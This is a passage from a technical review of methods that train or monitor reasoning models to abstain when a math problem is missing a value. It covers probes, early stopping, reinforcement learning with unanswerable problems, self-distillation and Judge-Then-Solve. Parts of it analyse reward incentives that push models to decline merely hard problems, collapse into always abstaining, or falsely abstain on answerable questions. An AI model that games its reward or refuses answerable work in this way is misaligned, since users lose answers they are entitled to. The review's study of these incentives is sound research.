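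On the two harder sets, the probes stopped the model on roughly a third or more of the problems it could have solved. One likely reason is that harder problems have longer traces, which give the probe more chances to cross the threshold by accident. Trace length can't be the whole explanation, because a simpler probe that the researchers checked equally often had a false-stop rate of only 2% to 21% on the same sets. Xie and colleagues think the original probes had learned a fragile mixture of signals specific to GSM8K.

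The monitored intervention might not do as badly. Xie and colleagues trained on 100 pairs of problems instead of 2,000, and their unanswerable versions had lost all the text before the question. They also counted every stop as final, whereas a false alarm in the original method only inserts an instruction, and the model can still solve the problem. The experiment shows that a probe can have a near-perfect AUROC (at least 0.98 here) on the kind of problem it was trained on and still need a new threshold for other kinds.

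### How reliable stopping rules are on solvable problems

In a survey and audit from November 2026, *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues compared ten early-stopping methods on five newer models. They recorded one full trace for each question and replayed it to every method, so that all of them worked from the same reasoning. The audit shows how often early stopping damages answers to ordinary questions, but it can't show whether a method prevents fabrication, because none of its eight benchmarks consists of missing-premise problems.

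DTSR (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026, *When Is Thinking Enough?*) has the model score how sufficient its reasoning so far is for answering, from 0 to 100. The table shows average accuracy on the math and science benchmarks.

| Model | Full reasoning | Phrase counting | DEER | Dynasor-CoT | DTSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60.4% | 59.0% | 57.3% | 53.4% | 58.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4% | 82.4% | 77.3% | 70.9% | 70.4% |
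| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2% | 80.2% | 68.6% | 51.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1% | 84.1% | 74.0% | 59.9% | 53.9% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 76.6% | 76.6% | 72.7% | 62.8% | 52.3% |

DEER and Dynasor-CoT lowered accuracy in every model, mostly by more than they had on SUM. For most of the ten methods, the most common failure was stopping before the model had reached a reliable answer. Phrase counting preserved accuracy, but the audit rates it as inefficient because it saved few tokens. That is an advantage for detecting missing values, because the program should rarely interrupt the reasoning on a solvable problem.

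Results for the same method vary widely between studies. Yang and colleagues first reported that DEER raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points, but Xiang and colleagues found a loss of 1.4 to 2.6 points on Qwen3 models, and the audit found a loss of 3 to 12 points. Xiang and colleagues also reported almost no loss for their own method, DTSR, while the audit found a loss of up to 28 points. They set the sufficiency threshold at 100, whereas the audit used a threshold of 80 and a variant of the method. The lower threshold may account for much of the difference.

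A forced stop doesn't always end the reasoning either. After early exits, nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's final answers contained signs of continued reasoning, such as "wait" or "hmm", compared with almost none of gpt-oss-20b's. This word-based measure is crude, but a model that resumes reasoning after the stop could still assume a missing value, such as 4 weekend hours, in its final answer.

### Access, cost and labeled data

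A probe needs the model's hidden activations, which are available to the model's developer, and to anyone if the model is open, but not to a customer who only receives text. DEER needs token probabilities and a way to interrupt and restart the model. Phrase counting needs only the trace, but the provider has to stream it in full.

Monitoring also takes time. A linear probe adds little computation, but the model has to generate extra text for every trial answer. In Xiang and colleagues' measurements on MATH-500, DEER shortened the average response from 4,480 to 2,601 tokens, yet the time per problem rose from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds. Trial answers are impractical when the answer is long text or code, because the program can't easily compare one version with the next.

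The probe's labeled data may be the hardest requirement to meet outside math. Developers can easily collect solvable problems, as Xie and colleagues note, but they can't anticipate all the ways users will leave something out. Each model also needs its own probe. Tsvilodub and colleagues avoid a separate monitor by training the model to stop by itself.

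## Training on problems that have no answer

Training can teach a model to stop when a value is missing, without an extra instruction or a monitoring program. Ordinary math training works against this, because every problem has an answer and abstaining never earns a reward. When researchers add unanswerable problems, most models learn to abstain on them, usually with a small loss of accuracy on answerable problems. In November 2026, training on a single unanswerable problem had a similar effect on two models, but it seems to have increased their tendency to abstain more than their ability to find missing values.

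### Reinforcement learning before and after

Song and colleagues measured how often four models replied "I don't know" to unanswerable questions before and after reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems. Unlike the comparisons of finished models, this isolates the effect of the training.

Refusal rates fell in all four models, in some cases by more than 80% in relative terms. The rates were already low before training, averaging at most about 20%. On UMWP, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%.

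The researchers then repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones from SUM. A response scored 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem or for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. Every prompt allowed the model to say "I don't know", so the models trained without SUM could also abstain, but they always scored 0 for it. The table compares the two kinds of training, with accuracy averaged over five answerable test sets.

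| Model | Refusal, UMWP | Refusal, SUM | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

Because only the training problems differed, this is strong evidence that training without unanswerable problems causes much of the models' failure to abstain. The three Qwen models lost the most accuracy on a 2023 competition set, by 7 to 10 percentage points, but that set has only 40 problems. None of them lost accuracy on MATH-500.

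The smallest model hardly learned to refuse. It almost never answered "I don't know", so it may have had too few chances to earn the reward. But when 30% of the training problems were unanswerable, its refusal rate reached about 90%.

### How many unanswerable problems to include

Song and colleagues also tried mixtures with 1%, 30% and 50% unanswerable problems. The 1% mixture had little effect on any model. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from about 80% with the 10% mixture to 95% with the 30% mixture, and the 50% mixture did not raise it further. But its accuracy on answerable problems fell from 55% with no unanswerable problems to about 45% with the 50% mixture, and Llama's fell from 36% to 25%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy stayed between 50% and 53% with every mixture.

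The reward helps explain the loss. Suppose a share q of the training problems is unanswerable, and the model can't tell whether a particular problem is one of them. Abstaining then gives an average reward of q, while answering gives (1 − q)a, where a is the model's chance of solving the problem if it has an answer. Abstaining therefore gives a higher average reward whenever a < q/(1 − q).

If 10% of the training problems are unanswerable, a model that can't tell them from answerable ones earns more reward by declining any problem it has less than an 11% chance of solving. With 30% the cutoff is 43%, and with 50% it is 100%, so the model would gain nothing by answering. Real models can partly tell the two kinds apart, which weakens the effect, but the reward still encourages them to decline problems that are merely hard. Song and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

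Gu and colleagues' models solved more hard problems and hesitated less after reinforcement learning that included missing-premise questions. The researchers tested them on 450 Omni-MATH problems and counted a problem as solved if any of eight responses was correct. This measure can miss cases where a model wrongly declines to answer, because a problem still counts as solved if the model declines seven times and answers correctly once.

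### Where the tax depends on the prompt

Song and colleagues call the fall in refusals a "hallucination tax" on reinforcement learning. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that whether refusals fall depends on the prompt. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on worked math solutions and then with reinforcement learning, which raised its average math accuracy from 46.6% to 67.2%. Its abstention rate on unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench fell from 59.5% to 49.9% when the prompt invited abstention, but rose from 38.7% to 45.2% when it didn't.

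Song and colleagues' prompts always included an invitation to abstain, so their experiment resembles the first condition. Part of the tax may be that the model stops responding to that invitation, which is a narrower loss than becoming worse at abstaining in general. The evidence is limited, though, because the 14-billion-parameter model started without any chat training and was trained with imitation as well as reinforcement learning.

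Li, Zhou and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning that rewards abstention. This training increased abstention mainly when the prompt asked for it, so a model that abstains well with such a prompt may not do so without one.

### Separating impossible problems from difficult ones

A model may say "I don't know" either because a problem has no answer or because it can't find the answer. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to reply "unsolvable" in the first case and "beyond my capabilities" in the second.

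Their unsolvable problems contain contradictions, not missing values. Applied to the pay problem, their method might add that the worker earns $100 on weekdays, although the other conditions give $75. To build such problems from competition mathematics, the researchers used a process they call Reverse Construction:

1. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model, solves an ordinary problem and writes out its reasoning.
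2. It plans a contradiction, either by adding a conflicting condition or by changing a reasoning step so that it breaks a mathematical rule.
3. A model writes a new problem that contains the contradiction but keeps the original's style.
4. DeepSeek-R1 looks for the contradiction. If it finds none, it sees the plan and judges again.
5. The researchers keep the problem if R1 confirms that it is unsolvable.

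Step 4 is lenient because a judge that has read the plan may accept a contradiction that isn't there. The researchers checked the test problems by hand, but apparently not the training problems. In one example, the added condition is that a four-digit number N leaves the same remainder as Q + R when divided by 7, where Q and R are the quotient and remainder of N divided by 1,000. The rest of the problem implies that N is 5,694, which leaves a remainder of 3, but Q + R is then 699, which leaves 6. A solver has to find N before it can see this conflict, but it can notice the worker's missing weekend hours before calculating anything.

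Most of the 637 training problems are puzzles, such as mazes, number grids and making 24 from given numbers. Programs can prove when such a puzzle has no solution. Only 82 of the problems come from a competition, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and 32 of those are unsolvable.

The training uses GRPO with 12 responses per problem and rewards them as follows:

- A correct solution earns 1, and so does "unsolvable" on an unsolvable problem.
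- A wrong answer earns 0.
- "Unsolvable" on a solvable problem costs 0.5.
- "Beyond my capabilities" earns λ(τ − β), where β is the share of the group's responses that are correct, τ is a target, and λ sets the size of the reward.

If three of 12 responses are correct, β is 0.25. With the target τ at 0.4, the model then receives a reward of 0.15λ for admitting that it can't solve the problem. If nine are correct, it receives a penalty of 0.35λ instead. The target rises from 0.4 to 1 over 400 training steps, because an improving model would eventually lose reward for every such admission if the target stayed fixed.

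The 0.5 penalty for calling a solvable problem unsolvable reduces the incentive to decline hard problems. Peng, Chen and colleagues calculate that without the penalty, a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem should call it unsolvable once it is 9% sure of that. With the penalty, the threshold rises to 37.5%.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) raises the penalty to 1 and trains on SUM with about 30% unanswerable problems. The model gets a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable problem, plus 0.7 if a verifier model confirms that the response explains what is missing. By the same calculation, the model should abstain when it is at least 52% sure that a problem is unanswerable, provided it can explain what is missing. If it can't, it should abstain only when it is at least 79% sure. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model abstained far more often than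 before and was competitive with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on unanswerable questions.

### Results of solvability training

The next table shows how the unsolvable problems and the penalty affected Qwen3-4B. Each score is an average over seven test sets, six of which are puzzles. All trained versions trained for 120 steps except the last, which trained for 320.

| Training | Solvable problems solved | Unsolvable problems detected |
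|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 38.8% |
| Solvable problems only, no penalty | 57.7% | 62.6% |
| Solvable problems only, with penalty | 65.2% | 44.4% |
| Both kinds, no penalty | 60.6% | 84.8% |
| Both kinds, with penalty | 62.6% | 81.5% |
| Both kinds, with penalty, longer training | 69.4% | 87.5% |

The penalty makes sense only when training includes unsolvable problems. Without them, the answer "unsolvable" is always wrong, so a model scores best by never giving it. Adding the penalty to training on only solvable problems cut Qwen3-1.7B's detection of unsolvable problems from 68.8% to 4.2%.

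Peng, Chen and colleagues conclude that models can't learn to detect unsolvable problems without training on some, but their results are mixed. Training Qwen3-4B on solvable problems alone raised detection from 38.8% to 62.6%. In a Llama model, the same training cut it from 34.6% to 4.1%, much like the hallucination tax. Qwen may have improved because proving a puzzle impossible takes the same thorough search as solving it, so practice at solving puzzles also helps with detecting impossible ones. That would not apply to problems with a missing number, because searching can't supply the number.

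The gains on competition mathematics were also much smaller than the average gains. After the longer training, Qwen3-4B detected 40.4% of the 47 unsolvable AIME problems (about 19), up from 14.8% (about 7). Its accuracy on the solvable ones hardly changed, going from 67.9% to 69.6%.

These results barely test whether the model can tell an impossible problem from one that is too hard for it. The fully trained Qwen3-4B never replied "beyond my capabilities" to an AIME problem, even though it failed about 30% of the solvable ones. Nearly all of the replies in which it admitted this limit came from two kinds of graph puzzle.

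### Learning from a copy of the same model

All of these rewards depend on labels showing which training problems are unanswerable. Rewarding every "I don't know" would not work. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, analyzed such a reward on answerable grade-school problems. If the reward is r for a correct answer and b for "I don't know", and the model answers correctly with probability p, abstaining brings a higher average reward whenever b > pr. Their model was right 70.1% of the time, so with r = 1, any b above about 0.70 pushes it toward saying "I don't know" to everything. In their tests on math, code and logic, no run with b below the threshold collapsed into always abstaining. Some runs with b slightly above it also avoided this collapse because training raised the model's accuracy soon enough.

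AbstentionOPSD, the method that Li and Gu published in November 2026, replaces the reward with imitation. It trains a model to behave without an instruction as it already behaves with one. This is a form of on-policy self-distillation. "Self-distillation" means that the model imitates a copy of itself, and "on-policy" means that it learns from text it has just written. In the usual version, which *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) describes, the copy has an advantage because it also sees the correct solution. Li and Gu's copy sees only their two-sentence instruction to answer if the question is answerable and otherwise abstain. Each training step works as follows:

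1. The model being trained, called the student, receives a problem without the instruction and writes 32 responses.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the instruction, the same problem and the student's text.
3. At every token, the program compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to each possible next token.
4. It adjusts the student to reduce the difference.

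In symbols, the training minimizes

L(θ) = E[ (1/T) Σₜ D( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π₀(· | c, x, y_<t) ) ]

Here x is the problem, c is the instruction, and y_<t is the student's response before token t. The student is π_θ and the teacher is π₀. E is the average over the student's responses, and T is the number of tokens in a response. Dividing by T stops one very long trace from outweighing many short ones. The difference D is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

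D(π_θ ‖ π₀) = Σᵥ π_θ(v) log( π_θ(v) / π₀(v) )

The sum runs over every possible next token v. "Reverse" means that the sum is weighted by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's, so D is large where a token has a high probability under the student but a low probability under the teacher.

Suppose the student has just written that the weekend hours are missing, and only two continuations are possible. The student gives 70% to assuming a number and 30% to abstaining, while the teacher gives 20% and 80%. Then D = 0.7 log(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.8), or about 0.58, and the update shifts the student toward abstaining. At "3 × 5 =", both give nearly all their probability to 15, so D is close to 0 and the student learns almost nothing. Most of the learning therefore happens where the instruction would have changed what the student wrote.

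### Ten updates on one payphone problem

Li and Gu trained on a single problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. In the original problem, the call costs $0.25 per minute for the first 16 minutes and $0.20 per minute after that, for a total of $8. The training version omits the opening price. They made ten updates with 32 new responses each, or 320 responses in total.

They tested the trained models on 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions, about four-fifths of them math. The table compares these models with the original ones, with the instruction used without training, and with self-distillation on 1,120 problems, about 60% of them unanswerable. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the table also includes a run on 672 unanswerable problems.

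| Model | Version | Overall | Answerable, correct | Unanswerable, abstained | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Original | 67.7% | 84.7% | 53.5% | 0.3% |
| | Instruction only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 69.6% | 0.6% |
| | 1,120 problems | 75.4% | 85.3% | 67.1% | 0.3% |
| | One problem | 73.1% | 83.8% | 64.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 66.9% | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| | Instruction only | 81.9% | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
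| | 1,120 problems | 82.8% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 0.9% |
| | 672 unanswerable problems | 86.0% | 89.1% | 83.4% | 1.2% |
| | One problem | 86.6% | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 68.0% | 92.1% | 47.8% | 0.0% |
| | Instruction only | 83.9% | 90.0% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| | 1,120 problems | 84.7% | 91.5% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
| | One problem | 87.4% | 89.1% | 85.9% | 2.6% |

In the two larger models, the student abstained more often than its teacher, the "instruction only" version. If Qwen3-4B had only learned to imitate the teacher, it would have abstained on about 75% of the unanswerable questions, and it came close to that rate after training on 1,120 problems. Ten updates on the same problem made it abstain even more often. It also declined to answer more of the answerable questions, so some of its higher score reflects a lower threshold for abstaining rather than better judgment.

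Li and Gu attribute the weaker result of the 1,120-problem run to its answerable problems, on which student and teacher already agree. Removing those problems raised the overall score from 82.8% to 86.0%, which supports their explanation. The remaining difference between training on the 672 unanswerable problems and training on just one is about four of the 744 test questions, too few to call either better. The larger set caused fewer false abstentions.

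The test also favors the one-problem version because more than half of the questions are unanswerable. If only 50 of every 1,000 requests lacked a value, then at Qwen3-4B's test rates, training on one problem would give about 20 more correct abstentions than the original model and 33 fewer correct answers. Training on 1,120 problems would give about 15 more correct abstentions and only 6 fewer correct answers.

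For Qwen3-1.7B, the instruction alone worked better than training on one problem. During training, the model's score reached 80.4% after the fourth update, then fell to 73.1%. The final version wrongly declined only 0.3% of answerable questions, so growing caution, which is Li and Gu's explanation, doesn't account for the fall. Stopping after the fourth update would have helped, but a developer would need labeled test questions to know when to stop.

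### How typical the payphone problem is

Li and Gu don't explain how they chose the payphone problem. They propose choosing training problems by calculating the training loss on four responses before any training and preferring problems where it is high. A high loss means the instruction would change much of what the model writes. The payphone problem ranked 541st of 599 candidates by this measure, yet it produced the best result of any single problem they tried.

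To test the selector, they trained Qwen3-4B separately on the two highest-ranked problems, two from the middle and the two lowest.

| Training problem | Rank | Overall | Unanswerable, abstained | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe with a question about emails | 1 | 83.9% | 80.2% | 3.5% |
| Liam's age given, Vince's age asked | 2 | 82.5% | 81.4% | 2.9% |
| Cost of potting soil, no price | 299 | 82.1% | 81.7% | 6.5% |
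| Bananas with a question about children | 300 | 81.7% | 82.9% | 6.8% |
| Payphone call | 541 | 86.6% | 86.1% | 3.2% |
| Bags of coins | 598 | 68.4% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| Angles of a triangle | 599 | 66.7% | 47.3% | 0.0% |

The researchers report a perfect rank correlation between the selector and the final score, but they leave out the payphone run. Including it lowers the correlation to about 0.64.

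The two problems at the bottom also appear to be answerable. In the triangle problem, one angle is twice the smallest and another is three times the smallest, so the angles are 30, 60 and 90 degrees. The coin problem asks how many coins someone had before finding 53 more, if the new total is over 200 and divides equally among eight bags. The smallest such total is 208, so the answer is 155. The deletion left enough information in both problems, so the teacher had no reason to abstain. The selector may therefore help find mislabeled problems. However, among the four problems that really lack an answer, a higher rank improved the score by at most 2.2 points.

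Those four runs averaged 82.6%, about the same as the run on 1,120 problems (82.8%) and the instruction alone (81.9%), with more false abstentions than either. Their average is a better estimate than 86.6% of what to expect from training on an arbitrary unanswerable problem. If Li and Gu tried several problems and kept the one with the best test score, 86.6% is too optimistic. Even if they chose the problem in advance, the paper reports no repeated training runs, so readers can't tell how much the score varies by chance.

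The claim that the method needs no labels holds for the loss, but the researchers drew the payphone problem and all the selector's candidates from a pool of problems they already knew were unanswerable. They didn't test whether the selector can find a good training problem in an unsorted collection.

### Control problems

To test whether any ten updates would make the model abstain more, even without a missing price, Li and Gu restored the missing sentence and trained Qwen3-4B on the complete payphone problem. The trained model scored 66.1% overall, slightly below the original model's 66.9%, and abstained on 45.8% of unanswerable questions. This is their most convincing control because the two training problems differ only in whether the price is given.

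Two other answerable problems gave less clear results. An algebra problem raised abstention only from 47.0% to 50.0%, but a simple problem about picking apples raised it to 60.9%. Li and Gu count both as failures to transfer. The apple result suggests that the instruction also changes how the model reasons about some complete problems, and that imitating this change can increase abstention a little.

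The training problem doesn't have to involve numbers. The researchers wrote five short non-mathematical questions, such as one that asks which item comes first under an unstated ordering rule. Training on one of these gave an average overall score of 80.7%, though false abstention averaged 5.4%. Training on a similar question that stated its rule gave 68.8%.

The request "Please provide a clear and concise answer to a general question", with no question attached, gave 83.2%. After training on it, the model abstained on 76.2% of unanswerable questions. It wrongly declined only 0.6% of answerable questions and solved 91.5%, slightly more than the original model. For a developer whose users mostly send complete problems, this request would be a better choice than the payphone problem.

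### What one example can teach

Training on requests that contain no question can't teach a model which numbers a wage calculation needs. The model must already have most of that ability, and the training changes how the model uses it. To test this, Li and Gu had a judge read only the reasoning traces for the 404 unanswerable questions and mark those in which the model identified what was missing. They then counted how often the model answered anyway.

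| Qwen3-4B | Traces that identify the gap | Of these, answered anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 316 | 135 (42.7%) |
| After 2 updates | 342 | 52 (15.2%) |
| After 5 updates | 350 | 30 (8.6%) |
| After 10 updates | 356 | 16 (4.5%) |

After training, the model was much less likely to identify a missing value and then invent one anyway. It also identified gaps in 356 traces, up from 316. The first change alone would have produced about three-quarters of the improvement, and the rest came with the additional written detections. The model may already have been detecting those gaps without writing them down, or the training may have made it check more carefully.

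The probe results weakly support the first explanation. Li and Gu fitted probes to the original model, and the same probes separated solvable from unsolvable problems almost as well in the trained model. Whatever they detect was therefore there before training and stayed in the same form. The support is weak because the probes may partly reflect what the model had already written.

The researchers also compared gradients, the directions in which training on a problem would first move the model's weights. The payphone problem's gradient closely matched the average gradient of unanswerable problems not used in training, with a cosine of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction. For the complete version of the payphone problem, the cosine was 0.52. This helps explain how training on one unanswerable problem can affect the model's behavior on many others, since they all push the weights in a similar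 direction. Across the different training problems, however, this similarity was only weakly related to the final score, so it doesn't explain why the payphone problem worked best.

Li and Gu also report that the gradient is almost perpendicular to the gradient for solving problems correctly (a cosine of 0.05), which they interpret as a sign that the training doesn't affect mathematical ability. But this evidence applies only to the first small step. Over ten updates, the model lost about 12 correct answers out of 340, and 11 of its responses to answerable questions were false abstentions. Its mathematical ability may well be intact, with the lost answers due mostly to these abstentions.

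The method depends on the teacher responding to the instruction. If the teacher also assumes a value for the weekend hours, the student has no better behavior to imitate. Li and Gu suggest using a stronger model as the teacher in such cases. Labeled training doesn't have this limit, because it can reward correct abstentions even when the instruction would rarely produce them, as long as the model sometimes abstains correctly by chance.

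Qwen3-4B was also a favorable case because, before training, about 63% of its failures on unanswerable questions came after it had identified the gap. In the two models that Gu and colleagues measured, only a third to two-fifths of failures did. Training that mainly stops a model from answering after it has noticed a gap would address a smaller share of those models' failures.

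## Training the model to judge answerability first

Li and Gu's training makes a model more likely to stop once it detects that a value is missing, but it may detect this at any point in the trace, or never. In May 2026, Gu and colleagues published Judge-Then-Solve (JTS), which trains a model to begin every reasoning trace by judging whether the problem has an answer, and to stop immediately if it judges that there is none. The trained models abstained on more unanswerable questions than models trained only with ordinary reinforcement learning, and they almost never answered after writing that something was missing. But they also declined to answer far more questions that did have answers.

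### The format

A JTS trace starts with a block in three parts. For the pay problem, it would read roughly like this:

- **Contextual Audit:** The worker earns $3 an hour on weekdays and $6 an hour at weekends, and she works 5 hours each weekday. Her weekly pay also depends on how many hours she works at weekends.
- **Integrity Check:** The problem doesn't give the weekend hours, and nothing else in it determines them.
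- **Conclusion:** UNANSWERABLE

The model must then end its trace immediately and say in its final answer which value is missing. If the problem had given 3 weekend hours, the model would conclude ANSWERABLE and continue the same trace until it reached $111.

After a negative verdict, the trace has no room left in which the model could assume 4 hours.

Gu and colleagues put these rules in the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, throughout training, so JTS combines an instruction with training. They report no test of the instruction on an untrained model, so it is unclear how much effect the instruction has by itself.

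### Warm-up on written examples

GRPO can only strengthen behavior that a model already sometimes produces, so the researchers first taught each model the format by fine-tuning it on 1,091 example responses to problems from Fan and colleagues' missing-premise collection. GPT-5.2 wrote the responses from prompts that stated whether each problem was answerable and, if so, gave the correct answer. GPT-5.2 therefore only had to justify a verdict it was given, while the trained model has to work out the verdict from the problem.

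The warm-up alone made the models overcautious. Before it, both models answered every answerable question in the test. Afterward, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered 88.9% and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking only 76.8%. This may be because a model can easily learn to write a critical audit without learning when the criticism is justified. Imitation also treats all departures from the examples alike, whereas a reward can penalize some kinds of mistakes more than others.

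### What the rewards add up to

In the second stage, GRPO rewards each response for three things. It earns 1 for following the format and 1 for consistency, which means that the final answer does what the verdict said it would. If it earns both, it also gets a task reward of 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention, 0 for a wrong or fabricated answer, and −1 for declining an answerable problem. A further reward of at most 0.1 in either direction depends on length. Without it, the totals are:

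| Problem | Response | Format | Consistency | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value missing | Abstains | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Value missing | Concludes ANSWERABLE and answers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Value missing | Concludes UNANSWERABLE but answers | 1 | 0 | none | 1 |
| Complete | Answers correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Complete | Answers wrongly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Complete | Abstains | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

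The third row is the clearest case of the detection-to-abstention gap, and it scores lower than fabricating an answer without noticing anything wrong. The researchers compare JTS with plain reinforcement learning, which uses GRPO with the task reward but no warm-up or required format. In plain reinforcement learning, both kinds of fabrication get a reward of 0, so the reward doesn't favor a model that acts on its own detections over one that never detects anything.

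The totals also determine how sure a model should be before it abstains. Let p be the probability that the problem lacks a value, as far as the model can tell, and let a be its chance of answering correctly if the problem is complete. The average rewards are:

- Abstaining: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- Answering: 2p + (2 + a)(1 − p) = 2 + a − ap

Abstaining earns more when 1 + 2p > 2 + a − ap, where p is the model's probability that a value is missing and a is its accuracy on complete problems. This simplifies to p > (1 + a)/(2 + a), so a model that solves 90% of complete problems should abstain once it is about 66% sure that a value is missing.

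The cutoff changes little with difficulty and never falls below 50%. It is 52% for a problem that the model has only a 10% chance of solving. Without a penalty for false abstention, the cutoff for the same problem would be 9%.

Plain reinforcement learning and JTS have the same cutoff, because the format and consistency rewards add 2 to both options. So if JTS models abstain more often, the cutoff isn't the reason.

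### How GRPO shifts the cutoff

The calculation assumes that training maximizes the average reward, but standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel the penalty for false abstention.

If one response in a group of eight abstains and the problem lacks a value, the rewards are one 3 and seven 2s, and the abstention is 0.875 above the average. If the problem is complete and the other seven responses answer it correctly, the rewards are one 1 and seven 3s, and the abstention is 1.75 below the average. A false abstention is therefore twice as far from the average as a justified one, which puts the cutoff at two-thirds for a model that always solves complete problems. But the standard deviation is also twice as large in the second case (0.66 against 0.33). Dividing by it gives advantages of +2.65 and −2.65, which moves the cutoff to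 one-half.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, proved a similar result for rewards that penalize wrong answers. When a model answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer, the division makes a penalty of any size act like a penalty of 1, which moves the cutoff to one-half. Bottman and Oblomkov leave out the division in their experiments and calculate that including it would have moved their threshold too.

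The practical effect may be modest. *TIAR* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a larger reward for abstaining on hard questions changes the group's average and standard deviation and so weakens the signal from correct answers. In its test, this lowered accuracy by 0.76%. For JTS, the reward implies a cutoff of 66% on paper, but the cutoff that training enforces is probably nearer 50%.

### Results against plain reinforcement learning

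The table compares the methods on Gu and colleagues' mixture of math and other questions. The first three percentage columns cover unanswerable questions, and the last two cover answerable ones.

| Model | Method | Detection | Abstention | Abstention given detection | Answer rate | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Unmodified | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 91.8% |
| | Check-first prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 99.6% | 89.1% |
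| | Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% | 99.4% | 90.3% |
| | JTS | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Qwen | Unmodified | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| | Check-first prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 98.8% | 94.0% |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 99.0% | 96.1% |
| | JTS | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 94.7% | 93.4% |

Plain reinforcement learning did no better at abstention than the check-first prompt, which needs no training. The trained model was slightly more accurate on answerable questions, and the user doesn't have to supply the prompt, but those are small gains for about eight hours of training on eight high-end GPUs.

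Compared with prompting, JTS helped Qwen almost entirely by getting it to abstain when it detected a gap, while DeepSeek improved mostly by detecting more gaps. The prompted Qwen model already detected 72.8% of the gaps, and with JTS it abstained on 72.4% of the questions. If the prompted DeepSeek model had acted on every detection, its abstention rate would have risen only from 52.7% to 56.5%, whereas with JTS it reached 88.5%.

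It is unclear why the audit helped one model find gaps and not the other. The DeepSeek model started with a lower detection rate and may have had more to learn from GPT-5.2's examples, which the plain version was not trained on. A fairer comparison would train both versions on the same number of examples written by GPT-5.2, with the verdict at the start for one version and no verdict for the other.

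The paper also reports two detection rates for Qwen after plain reinforcement learning, 77.8% in the text and 69.4% in the table. The table's figure is consistent with the reported 91.7% rate of abstaining once a gap is detected. If 77.8% is right, JTS detected fewer gaps than plain training did, and even more of its advantage comes from abstaining when it does detect one.

When the models detect that a question is unanswerable, they abstain more than 99% of the time. The format helps explain this, since it requires a model to stop after writing UNANSWERABLE, as does training with a reward for abstaining. Nearly all of the remaining failures come from gaps that the model never mentions. These make up 11.3% of the unanswerable questions for DeepSeek and 27.1% for Qwen, and a stricter link between verdict and answer wouldn't prevent them.

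Gu and colleagues trained each version only once and repeated the evaluation with three random seeds. The repeats measure how much one trained model's responses vary, but not how much results would vary between training runs. The DeepSeek model's 35.8-point advantage over plain training is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the Qwen model's 8.8-point advantage is less certain.

The researchers also argue that JTS preserves a model's uncertainty. On unanswerable questions, the average entropy of the next token, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more options, rose from 0.36 to 0.63. But the trained model was writing different text. A short explanation of what a problem leaves out will tend to have higher entropy than a page of arithmetic, however certain the model is, because the explanation can be phrased in many ways while "3 × 5 =" has only one correct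 continuation. Comparing entropy at the same point in the same text would be a better test.

### The price on answerable questions

JTS raised false abstention to 7.6% in the DeepSeek model and 5.3% in the Qwen model, compared with 0.6% and 1.0% after plain reinforcement learning.

The loss of accuracy may be larger than the table shows. The evaluation sets abstentions aside before it grades answers, so the "correct" column may be a share of answered questions, not of all questions. This would explain why, after the warm-up alone, the Qwen model answered 76.8% of the answerable questions but had a correct rate of 89.0%, which is impossible if both are shares of the same total. If so, the final JTS models solved about 80% and 88% of all answerable questions, down from 91.8% and 97.5% before training, a loss of 12 and 9 percentage points instead of 5 and 4.

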